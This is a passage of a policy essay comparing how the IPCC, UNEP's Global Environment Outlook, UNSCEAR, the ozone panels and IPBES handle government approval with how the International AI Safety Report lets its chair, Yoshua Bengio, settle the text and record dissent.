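Many developed countries, the small island states and many of the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. They argue that the stocktake should use the latest science because it will guide decisions on emissions targets and climate finance. Vanuatu said at Lima that delay would deprive countries of important information before key meetings. The Netherlands said at Bangkok that reports delivered after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. Countries might have to do without, for example, an agreed view of how far some warming can be reversed (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*).

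India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya lead the other group, with support from some African and Arab states. These countries want longer gaps between reviews, and time for researchers in developing countries to publish work that the authors can use. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser". Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, adds that they also want more room for governments to coordinate their positions at home.

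They also object to the stocktake as a deadline. India called it "extraneous" to the IPCC, and pointed out that even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, no working group report of the eighth could be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. Burundi worried that a rushed error could do real harm in vulnerable states, which may base their adaptation plans on IPCC data.

The complaint about capacity is serious, because a ministry with one climate scientist would struggle to read three long reports within five months. Hungary answered that extending deadlines does not make a process more inclusive. That is fair, but such a ministry would still have just as much to read.

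Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that a majority at Lima favoured the faster schedule and a "smaller, but growing" group opposed it. After the Bangkok meeting, Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that most countries "across geographies and levels of development" wanted the timetable to align with the stocktake (*IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*).

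### The charge of deliberate delay

Several people have accused the second camp of stalling. At Lima, Antigua and Barbuda said that some interventions seemed aimed "more at delay than progress". Lisa Schipper, a geographer at the University of Bonn who worked on the sixth assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. After Addis Ababa, an envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief it was a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports. An official from a developed country told reporters, more mildly, that some of the arguments were "quite obviously quibbling" (The Jakarta Post, *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet*, 2026).

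India replied at Addis Ababa that its position was not about logistics and that it had "profound concerns" about whether scientists from developing countries could participate meaningfully. Saudi Arabia made the same accusation against its critics, saying that the political priorities of a "select group" must not drive the work plan. Both countries could also point out that they had demanded a discussion of the timetable in Bangkok, when many of their critics had preferred to wait.

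Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the talks for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief she thought the blocking governments had genuine grievances, including the treatment of equity in climate models and co-chairs who had not engaged enough with their proposals. But she thought the practical problems they cited could be overcome, and speculated that these were cover for reasons the governments would not give in public. She noted that small island states and many of the poorest countries have even less capacity but had not raised the same concern.

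Nobody outside those governments can establish their motives, but the deadlock favours those that want a later timetable, whether or not anyone intends it to. Each session that ends without a decision makes a 2028 timetable harder to meet, while the 2029 dates remain available. Skea said in April that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. A government that prefers option 3 can therefore get something close to it by not agreeing to any timetable.

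### Working without a timetable

Scientists kept working on the reports in the meantime. The IPCC finished selecting authors in August 2025, and the lead authors of all three groups met for the first time that December. Work also continued on a special report on cities, due in March 2027, and on two manuals for counting emissions. At Lima, governments approved a budget and a work plan for 2026 alone, so that each group could go ahead with that year's meetings.

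Skea had called such year-by-year planning the "worst option". Climate Analytics (2025) wrote that the work could advance but "lacks planning security". IPCC authors are unpaid volunteers who must fit drafting around their jobs. Researchers who want the assessment to consider their papers also need to know the cut-off date. Winston Chow, a co-chair of the impacts group, told governments in Bangkok that the scientists were waiting for a clear signal about the timeline.

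At Addis Ababa, some governments objected to budget proposals because the planned spending implied a particular timetable, and the session ended with no budget for 2027. The IPCC had funds, but its secretariat may not spend them without an agreed budget. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, wrote that failure would have "severely curtailed" the IPCC's activities, including authors' meetings.

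Governments met again online at the start of December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on the 4th. They deferred the timetable to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027, which falls after Skea's deadline for a 2028 schedule. The IPCC's press release, quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), said the agreement would let work continue on all planned products. Vautard called the release "optimistic", even "misleading", and said the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Three days later, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session reported that the budget was only partial, which Skea described as a "severe compromise".

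More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online session difficult for them. According to Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, fewer than ten managed to take part.

### Why nobody forced a vote

The IPCC's fallback rule allows votes on procedural questions, and the choice of a publication date seems to be one. Antigua and Barbuda told the Lima session that governments do not normally negotiate the timetable. A majority apparently favoured 2028, so a vote might have ended the dispute quickly.

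Governments have several likely reasons for not invoking the rule. The panel itself has to judge that consensus is impossible, and a camp that expects to lose can always propose more talks. At Bangkok, Skea noted a lack of consensus on one item after another, and each time he responded with a huddle, a softer text or a deferral. He closed the session by reminding members of their duty to use their best endeavours to reach consensus, which the same rule requires. The majority did not press for a vote either. When India objected to minutes that recorded how many countries held each view, Belgium replied that nobody was asking to move away from consensus.

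Winning a vote in 2026 might also have made the later approvals harder. The governments that lost would return in 2028 to approve the summaries line by line, and a few determined delegations can seriously disrupt that process. India hinted at this in Bangkok when it said that leaders had not seriously considered developing countries' points during the sixth assessment, and that this had made the approvals difficult. The right to vote on procedure is therefore less useful than it appears while the findings still need everyone's consent.

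### The Global Environment Outlook

UNEP's Global Environment Outlook covers climate change, the loss of nature, land degradation and pollution. For the seventh edition, 287 scientists from 82 countries wrote the main report. Governments met in Nairobi at the end of October 2025 to approve a summary for policymakers, as they had for the sixth edition in 2019, but could not agree on one.

This time governments disagreed about content. The Guardian reported that Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Turkey, Argentina and the United States had objected to references to fossil fuels, plastics and eating less meat, among other things. These subjects are close to the centre of the report, which argues for an overhaul of the energy, food and materials systems. Cutting every passage that a government opposed would have left a summary that no longer represented the report.

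Robert Watson, one of the assessment's co-chairs and a former chair of the IPCC, told the BBC that a small number of countries had "hijacked" the process. By his account, the US stayed away from the meeting until the very end, then joined by phone to say it could not agree with most of the text. Watson was defending his own report, and the objectors would no doubt describe the week differently. They had some grounds for seeing advice on diets and subsidies as policy, and governments are entitled to refuse to sign policy they reject. Britain, speaking for a group of 28 countries, answered that states may protect their national interests but that the science is not negotiable.

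UNEP published the full report on 9 December 2025, during the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, without an approved summary. The authors kept their findings on fossil fuels and plastics but lost the endorsement of all the governments, including the many that had been ready to give it.

### What an objector can block

Both failures involved groups of countries, so neither shows clearly what one government can do alone. Governments seem to find it much easier to object when others object too. At Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia gave way once it was the only objector left, whereas at Bangkok 18 delegations opposed the chair's text.

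The two cases differ most in what happened by default when talks failed. UNEP could publish the chapters without the governments' approval, so the objectors in Nairobi could block only the summary. At the IPCC, governments control the calendar and the budget. A small group of them has delayed agreement on the dates of three reports that authors are already drafting, and in October 2026 it came close to stopping some of the work on them. For anyone designing an assessment, deciding what gets published when governments disagree is probably more important than deciding how many of them must agree.

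These cases are a poor guide to which countries would block an assessment of AI. The objectors in Nairobi included several large producers of oil and gas, and the IPCC camps follow old divisions from the climate treaty. The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China, and many other governments have not yet worked out what they would want a report to leave out. The two failures also don't show how often approval fails, since governments have approved dozens of environmental summaries without making the news.

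The effect of a similar deadlock on an AI risk assessment is easier to estimate. Thirty-five months passed between the Istanbul session in January 2024 and the December 2026 meeting. Most of what was known about the climate at the start of that period is still true. If AI capabilities double every four to seven months, they would grow between 32-fold and about 430-fold in 35 months. An annual report delayed that long would miss at least two editions.

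## Radiation, ozone and biodiversity panels: other roles for governments

Governments can take part in an assessment without negotiating its summary. They can choose the scientists, supply data or set the questions, and they decide afterwards how to respond to the findings. Three long-running international arrangements divide these powers differently.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has separate assessment panels for atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Of the three, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) most closely resembles the IPCC.

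| Body | Who settles the summary | Main powers of governments | Time from request to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Scientists sent by member states | Choosing scientists, supplying data, requesting reports | About three years for its Fukushima study |
| Ozone science panel | The panel itself | Setting the areas of focus, funding | About three years for the 2026 assessment |
| Ozone technology panel | The panel itself | Requesting reports, appointing members, funding | About four months for some requests, usually under a year for special task forces |
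| IPBES | Member governments | Choosing topics, agreeing outlines, approving summaries | About three years |

An IPCC assessment takes about twice as long as the major reports in the table. Government approval can't be the main reason, because governments also approve IPBES summaries, and IPBES reports take no longer than the others.

### Radiation: member states send the scientists

The UN General Assembly set up UNSCEAR in 1955, when fallout from nuclear weapons tests was alarming the public. Its members are states, which appoint scientists to represent them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) says that governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them.

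The committee's June 2018 session lasted four days and included 27 member states, four observer countries and more than 150 scientists, according to a United Nations account of the debate on the committee's report. The committee now has 31 members. It normally works by consensus, so a delegation's scientists can still press an objection, but a foreign ministry that dislikes the result has no later session where it can delay the wording.

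Governments debate the report after the scientists finish it. A General Assembly committee held its debate and took action in a single meeting on 6 November 2018, according to a United Nations report on the proceedings. The Assembly then passes a resolution acknowledging the work, which Pouget and colleagues think adds to the work's legitimacy.

This arrangement seems to have avoided conflict among governments. In 2024 Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that UNSCEAR still had "consensus support" in an increasingly divided world. That support did not protect the committee's funding. The same United Nations account mentions a cut in its regular budget and its reliance on unpredictable voluntary contributions.

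The committee's findings have been more controversial outside government. In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, it decided to study the radiation doses and their effects, and it published the full study in April 2014. It expected no discernible increase in radiation-related illness among the public. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' campaign group, replied that the study played down the risks and relied too heavily on data from the nuclear industry and the Japanese authorities. Control over the wording does not address a complaint about the data, and an AI assessment that depended on developers' own test results would face the same complaint.

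### Ozone: the panels sign off their own reports

The ozone panels do not need governments to approve their conclusions. UNEP's *Background document on institutional arrangements of existing science-policy interfaces* (2023) describes them as "the decision-making bodies regarding their work and output". They report to the parties, the governments that have joined the treaty.

For the 2026 scientific assessment, the parties to the ozone treaty adopted a decision on areas of focus in 2023. The decision is listed in *Establishment, organization, terms of reference*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. A discussion paper went to scientists in 2024. According to the schedule published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, author teams then wrote drafts for two rounds of external review, in autumn 2025 and April 2026. The assessment could cite only papers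 that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026.

A panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to review the ozone assessment's executive summary. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* calls this the "Final Author Meeting", and the schedule has no step for government approval. The executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of December.

In 1989, the panels' first terms of reference, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, called for a ten-page executive summary that policymakers could understand and use. The 2026 summary is 55 pages long. IPCC summaries also grow during approval, but scientists can evidently produce long summaries without diplomats being involved.

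The schedule allowed three to four months between the last acceptance date for cited papers and completion of the summary. At the doubling times cited by the UN AI Panel, AI capabilities would grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 in that time. The four-year gap between editions would be a larger problem for AI. Citing only papers accepted by journals would also exclude much of the newest evidence, because AI researchers often publish important work outside peer review.

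Governments do not always read ozone assessments promptly either. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/20* called for one set of reports by 31 December 2010, for discussion at meetings during 2011. But the science panel's co-chairs can bring urgent matters to the parties between assessments, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*.

### How the technology panel handles dissent and urgent requests

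The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has more detailed rules than the other ozone panels. Governments nominate its members, who number about 18 to 22, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, members cannot currently represent a government or take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

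The panel develops its reports by consensus, and they "must reflect any minority views appropriately". This is mandatory, but "appropriately" does not specify how much space a dissenter gets.

Five specialist committees do much of the work, on subjects such as refrigeration and fire suppression. The panel reviews their final reports and forwards them to the parties, making only editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted. It may attach its own comments, so governments can see both views if the panel disagrees with a committee. Two thirds of the panel can vote to dismiss a member, and three quarters can vote to exclude one from a topic because of a conflict of interest.

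The panel publishes a progress report every May or June, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. Governments can also ask for reports on specific questions. The panel can set up a temporary task force with outside experts for these reports, and needs the parties' confirmation only if the task force lasts more than a year.

The experts' quickest regular advice is on methyl bromide, a pesticide that the treaty has phased out except for uses that governments agree are critical. A government that wants an exemption must apply by 24 January. A specialist committee publishes its first recommendations about four months later, around May. It then takes further information from the applicants and sends final recommendations to the parties' meeting at the end of the year. Governments usually decide within a year.

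The parties allow exceptions to this calendar in emergencies, and the committee responsible for the substance handles the request. An AI assessment could likewise have a standing group that answers narrow questions between its main reports. The group would need to work faster than most of the ozone task forces, since AI capabilities can grow several-fold in a year.

### Biodiversity: approval with shorter cycles

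IPBES is an intermediate case, since it keeps government approval but spends less time on each assessment. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, puts the IPBES cycle at three years in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

IPBES is faster than the IPCC, probably in part because it forms a working group when governments want a topic covered and dissolves it afterwards, while the IPCC's working groups are permanent. IPBES also accepts government reports, publications by nonprofits, and indigenous and local knowledge when the experts consider them relevant and credible. An AI assessment would need similar flexibility. Pouget and colleagues think IPBES's flexibility has made it less consistent and less relevant to policy.

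They also describe IPBES's approval process as typically less detailed than the IPCC's. But its written procedures define approval as line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus, so a determined government has much the same power to hold up a sentence. At both bodies, governments express dissent by negotiating over the wording.

The platform's best-known report is its 2019 global assessment. When governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in December 2022, they cited the assessment as evidence that biodiversity is deteriorating worldwide. In the same sentence they cited the *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, which comes from the biodiversity treaty's secretariat and does not go through line-by-line approval. Governments were willing to rely on both reports, though the citations don't prove that either one changed a government's mind.

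### Whether governments listen to findings they did not approve

Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. But the ozone panels influenced policy without governments approving their text, which suggests that such approval is not essential.

The ozone panels clearly have influence in routine matters. Governments keep a list of permitted uses of ozone-depleting substances as "process agents", chemicals that factories use while making other products. They have revised the list several times in light of the technology panel's advice. Governments also follow a set procedure for exemptions, in which the experts' recommendations normally lead to a decision.

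Every country has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The panels deserve only part of the credit, since industry also had to find substitutes and governments had to pay for the change. But the treaty evidently worked without governments approving the panels' assessments.

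The panels have also reported findings that individual governments might have preferred to omit. Axios' *UN report* (2023) reports the 2022 assessment's finding that rogue emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, had fallen significantly since 2018. Factories in north-eastern China had been the main source. In a line-by-line approval session, China could have contested any sentence about these emissions.

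Findings about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product, have had a more mixed reception. Scientists' estimates of emissions, based on atmospheric measurements, are higher than the amounts countries report. After governments adopted a decision on the problem in 2023, the science and technology panels both prepared responses, which appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Plenary presentations*.

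The gap remained when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. They had adopted decisions about HFC-23 in each of the four previous years, so the panels had kept the subject on the agenda without getting a strong response. Governments also failed to agree on new atmospheric monitoring stations.

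Governments in the ozone regime also disagree over how to respond to a finding, but their disagreement does not stop the panels from publishing it. This would be a considerable advantage for an AI risk assessment, because a government that opposed a regulation would have to oppose the regulation itself instead of weakening the evidence for it a year earlier.

Governments choose the ozone panels' areas of focus, fund the work and appoint the technology panel. In Kigali they also restructured one of the technology panel's committees and allowed two others to report only every two years. The ozone panels show that governments can use findings without approving them, but not that governments can be left out of the process altogether.

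### How far AI resembles these fields

A sceptic could reply that the ozone and radiation bodies had an easier job. Perhaps governments leave scientists alone when the science is settled, few companies make the product, or the questions are narrow.

Ozone science is less settled than this suggests. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% of production would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger feedstock emissions than expected. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Even so, the underlying chemistry changes little between assessments. Radiation science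 is also relatively stable, which is one reason Pouget and colleagues consider UNSCEAR a poor model for AI.

The evidence on AI lacks this stability, but fast-changing evidence does not obviously make government approval more suitable. Political bargaining is particularly risky when the science is uncertain, such as when experts must assign likelihoods to future scenarios, because negotiators can then find respectable reasons for many different wordings.

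AI does resemble the ozone case in having few leading producers. That could make regulation easier to organise, but it also means that companies with an interest in the result hold much of the evidence. Atmospheric scientists can detect CFC-11 or HFC-23 without a factory's permission. Outside researchers can test AI models that are on sale, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and for much of the data on how people use AI.

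The technology panel has a useful rule for experts with commercial ties. Members must disclose their interests every year, but may withhold confidential commercial information if they say they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on the related topics. If an AI panel applied this rule strictly, it could lose company researchers from the discussions where it most needed their knowledge. It could still question them, since the technology panel's rules let excluded members answer questions.

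Panels have narrow mandates more by choice than because of the fields they cover. The technology panel does not recommend policies or judge national plans, and UNSCEAR avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. An AI body could set similar limits, for example by assessing only what current systems can do and how well their safeguards work.

The condition AI most clearly lacks is a treaty like the Montreal Protocol. Article 6 requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The governments that receive an ozone report have therefore already promised to limit certain chemicals and must periodically consider whether the limits are adequate. No worldwide treaty requires governments to do this for AI, so they could praise a report and then ignore it, whether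 or not they had approved its text. National laws could create a smaller obligation of this kind, for example by requiring a regulator to reconsider its safety thresholds after each assessment.

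## The International AI Safety Report: a chair with the final word

The main international assessment of AI risk also does not require government approval. About 30 governments nominate experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the text. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

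The report began at the Bletchley Park summit, where the attending countries agreed on 2 November 2023 to support a scientific report on the most advanced AI, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat. He was to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit, about six months later.

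### Who writes it and who comments

The UK government published the rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024). It said the IPCC's practice had helped inspire them, but they omit that practice's most distinctive feature, the approval session. They also give the chair powers that belong to governments or elected groups of scientists at the IPCC. As chair, Bengio decides the scope, picks the writers and makes the final decisions on content, "including wording in the final version".

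The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), involved the following groups.

| Group | Members in 2026 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio | Decides scope, writers and final text |
| Writing team | 33 researchers, two of them lead writers | Drafts and revises |
| Senior advisers | 24 prominent researchers | Comment on the draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Gives technical feedback |
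| Outside reviewers | 18 companies, about 30 civil society groups | Comment on the draft |
| Secretariat | Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, a Quebec research institute | Runs the process and collates comments |

The writers send early drafts to specialists in each subject. They then send a combined draft to the panel of government nominees, the senior advisers, companies such as OpenAI, and civil society groups such as the Mozilla Foundation. These groups all comment at the same stage, and the writers use the comments "where appropriate".

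Governments can nominate whomever they like. In 2024 Britain sent its chief scientific adviser, the United States an official from its Commerce Department, and Japan a scientist from Sony. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the country's research funding agency, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that his job was mainly to connect Irish AI researchers to the report. Members also promote the findings in their own countries. A vacancy does not hold up the work. For example, Australia had yet to name anyone in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

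### What happens when the panel disagrees

Bengio and the secretariat first seek consensus among the panel, which should meet at least twice for each report. If the panel doesn't reach consensus, Bengio decides. The secretariat then circulates a near-final version, and any panel member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Because the Chair has the final word, a panel member who objects can have the objection recorded for readers but can't delay publication. Only panel members have this option under the rules. A writer or senior adviser who disagrees with a passage has to rely on the disclaimer, under which the 2026 edition "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of individual writers or advisers, or of "any of the governments that have supported its development".

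Bengio has the final word on the report's text but disclaims it as not necessarily representing his views. The disclaimer suits a synthesis, in which a chair may approve a fair description of a position he thinks is wrong. Until October 2025, the disclaimer was odder because it lacked the word "necessarily" and so implied that the report did not represent his views at all.

It is harder to tell how often Bengio has overruled anyone, because the rules don't require him to give reasons or publish the comments he rejects. The 2026 edition describes the writing team as "jointly" having full discretion under his leadership, which sounds more collegial than the rules. Both descriptions could be accurate if he rarely has to use his power.

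The rules formally cover only the first report and call for a review before any later one. In July 2025, while the second edition was in preparation, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still presented them as the current procedure. According to the UK government (2025), the chair and the panel had agreed the procedures for the first report, so the governments' own nominees had accepted that the chair could overrule them.

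### Two editions and two updates

The series has kept to a much faster schedule than the environmental assessments.

| Publication | Date | How recent the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Prepared in the six months after Bletchley |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Text finalised in December 2024 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Included test scores from August 2025 |
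| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Included attack tests on models released up to July 2025 |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | Evidence published before December 2025 |

The speed had drawbacks, which Bengio (2024) acknowledged in the interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. He had left many issues out or covered them only briefly. He had also excluded companies from the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, although they produced much of the relevant research. He promised to take evidence from them for the next version.

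After OpenAI's o3 model made the finished text of the first full edition out of date, Bengio added his own comments on the model's test results. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (2025) reports that he noted o3's breakthrough on a reasoning test, a result he had believed was out of reach until recently. Under line-by-line approval, the chair would have had to leave the text as it was or ask governments to discuss an addition.

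But a note from the chair could not keep the report current for a whole year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The Key Updates are short reports on a few subjects where the evidence has changed most.

The first one dealt mainly with capabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best models scored about 26% in August 2025, while models from early 2024 had scored below 5%. The time horizon of the leading AI agents on software tasks had grown roughly sevenfold in a year, from 18 minutes to over two hours. By early October, the evidence in the January edition was about ten months old. At the doubling times the UN AI Panel cites, that delay corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7.

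The second update, also by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered safeguards. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In developers' tests, attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

The two updates came out 41 days apart, one day less than the minimum for the IPCC's shortest round of review. Governments could not have approved both line by line on that schedule. But the report stays current only if the updates continue, and by December 2026 the evidence in the February edition was a year old.

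### Ireland's two notes

The interim report records dissent in a short section near the end called "Differing views", which follows Bengio's account of the report's limitations. The section contains two entries, both from Seoighe.

In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The report acknowledged that the future of AI was not fixed, but he thought its language could leave readers feeling that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then pay the report less attention. In the second, he asked for later versions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, along with the regulations that might help. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments carried out before companies deploy AI systems, and called the lack of such discussion a "significant omission".

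Each entry is only a few lines long and appears under Seoighe's name and country. The report prints no reply. Neither entry disputes a particular finding, so a reader can't tell which passages he thought too gloomy or what he would have written instead. A policymaker would learn only that Ireland's expert wanted a different emphasis.

The second note seems to have had more effect. In January 2025 Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that the British team had dealt with this in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist in Dublin, had joined the core writing group. He no longer seemed troubled by the report's focus on risk, which he described as its job.

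Ireland got much of what it wanted without delaying the interim report, which came out in time for the Seoul summit. At the IPCC, Saudi Arabia once withdrew an objection to avoid being the only country named in a footnote. Seoighe apparently did not mind being the only person named, perhaps because he was asking for additions rather than cuts.

After what he called extensive consultation, however, Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covered bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects, which the previous edition had addressed. Bias and privacy are close to the concerns Ireland had raised, so even when a panel member persuades the chair to add a subject, the chair can drop related ones from the next edition.

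The interim report states that its contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", so one dissenter among 32 nominees also does not mean that the others agreed with everything. A "Differing views" section therefore records only the objections that somebody felt strongly enough to sign.

### How the 2026 edition treats a dispute among economists

Most disagreement appears in the main text. In its summary of AI's effects on jobs, for example, the 2026 edition states as its own prediction that general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, then reports that economists disagree about the consequences. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career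 workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Both groups of economists could accept this passage. Several could have objected if it misrepresented them, because Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser and David Autor and Anton Korinek were informal reviewers. The passage also separates the evidence from the predictions, so new employment figures would make only part of it out of date.

But a finance minister would not learn from it how many economists hold each view, how likely either outcome is, or what evidence would settle the matter. An IPCC author writing about a similar dispute would have to rate the evidence and the level of agreement. The AI report's wording is easy for everyone to accept partly because it commits nobody to an estimate.

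The 2026 edition covers the pace of AI progress in more detail. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible before 2030, and adds four scenarios from the OECD, along with forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. These give officials something more specific to plan for without requiring the writers to agree on one future.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

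The interim report's panel had nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. By the 2026 edition, the OECD had joined the panel and the United States was no longer on it. Bengio says 29 countries nominated a representative. They include China, India, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or was pulling out of international commitments, as it did that January with the World Health Organization. The US could have asked the report to note its differing views, but the contents page of the 2026 edition lists no section for them. Recording dissent works only for governments that want to stay involved. Readers can see that the US is missing from the panel, but not what, if anything, it disliked.

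"Backing" is also a loose term here. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes the whole report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announced the launch of the 2026 edition, instead attributes the backing to the panel of nominees. This is more accurate, since no government approved the text and, according to the disclaimer, it need not reflect governments' views. The clearest political support came from Britain and India, whose ministers wrote forewords.

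The US decision did not delay publication, whereas American opposition had helped to block UNEP's summary in Nairobi four months earlier. The AI report also kept its American expertise, with writers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But it lost political legitimacy in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. That loss is serious, but the alternative might have been no report, or one that the US had weakened.

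Two weeks later, governments met in Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. Bengio had told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that he did not expect treaties from it but hoped for informal coordination.

A more visible result came in August 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which dozens of researchers, companies and officials helped to prepare, drew its research proposals largely from the International AI Safety Report. This shows that researchers find the report useful, but it is weaker evidence that governments listen to it, and Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers sat on the steering committee for the Singapore paper.

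### How much depends on Bengio

Bengio has strong public views on AI risk. He told Transformer that several dangers had been "only theoretical until this year" and, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Readers who disagree may suspect that his views influence the report's choice of subjects and tone, as Seoighe's first note hinted. He also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) shows, so any bias he has could affect both main international assessments.

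The best check on the chair is the range of people he has recruited. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such warnings. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Narayanan and Kapoor cannot outvote the chair, but a public complaint from either would damage the report.

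This protection still depends on the chair, who chooses the people meant to keep him in check. The 2024 rules set no term of office and give the panel no way to replace him. Organizers who want to keep the chair's discretion could fix this by limiting the chair's term and publishing the reasons for each overruled objection, neither of which would delay a report much.

### A British secretariat and a small membership

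Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The secretariat advises on who should write the report, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits, all of which could influence the text without anyone issuing an instruction. The Crown also owns the report's copyright. Bengio responds that the British government agreed from the start that the scientists would have complete independence. Britain took on the secretariat only until governments could agree on a long-term international home for it, but was still running it in 2026.

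Poorer countries have little influence over the text. Membership of the panel follows the guest list at Bletchley, so most governments have no seat. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries on the panel. Nearly all of the writers work in Europe or North America, and the clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. The 2026 edition cautions that risks may take different forms in different countries, and it estimates that under 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

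Some reviewers, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, help to fill the gap. Bengio also presents the narrower scope as a way to complement the UN AI Panel, whose members come from all regions. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not help a government without a seat to challenge the report's account of cyberattacks or biological weapons. These threats affect countries whether or not their people use much AI. At the IPCC, even a small delegation has the right to challenge what a report says, though it may struggle to stay until the end of the session.

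### Relying on published sources

The rules allow the report to cite high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, which makes its evidence months or years more recent than if it relied on journals alone. This doesn't help with results that companies keep private, such as tests of unreleased models. The 2026 edition acknowledges that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

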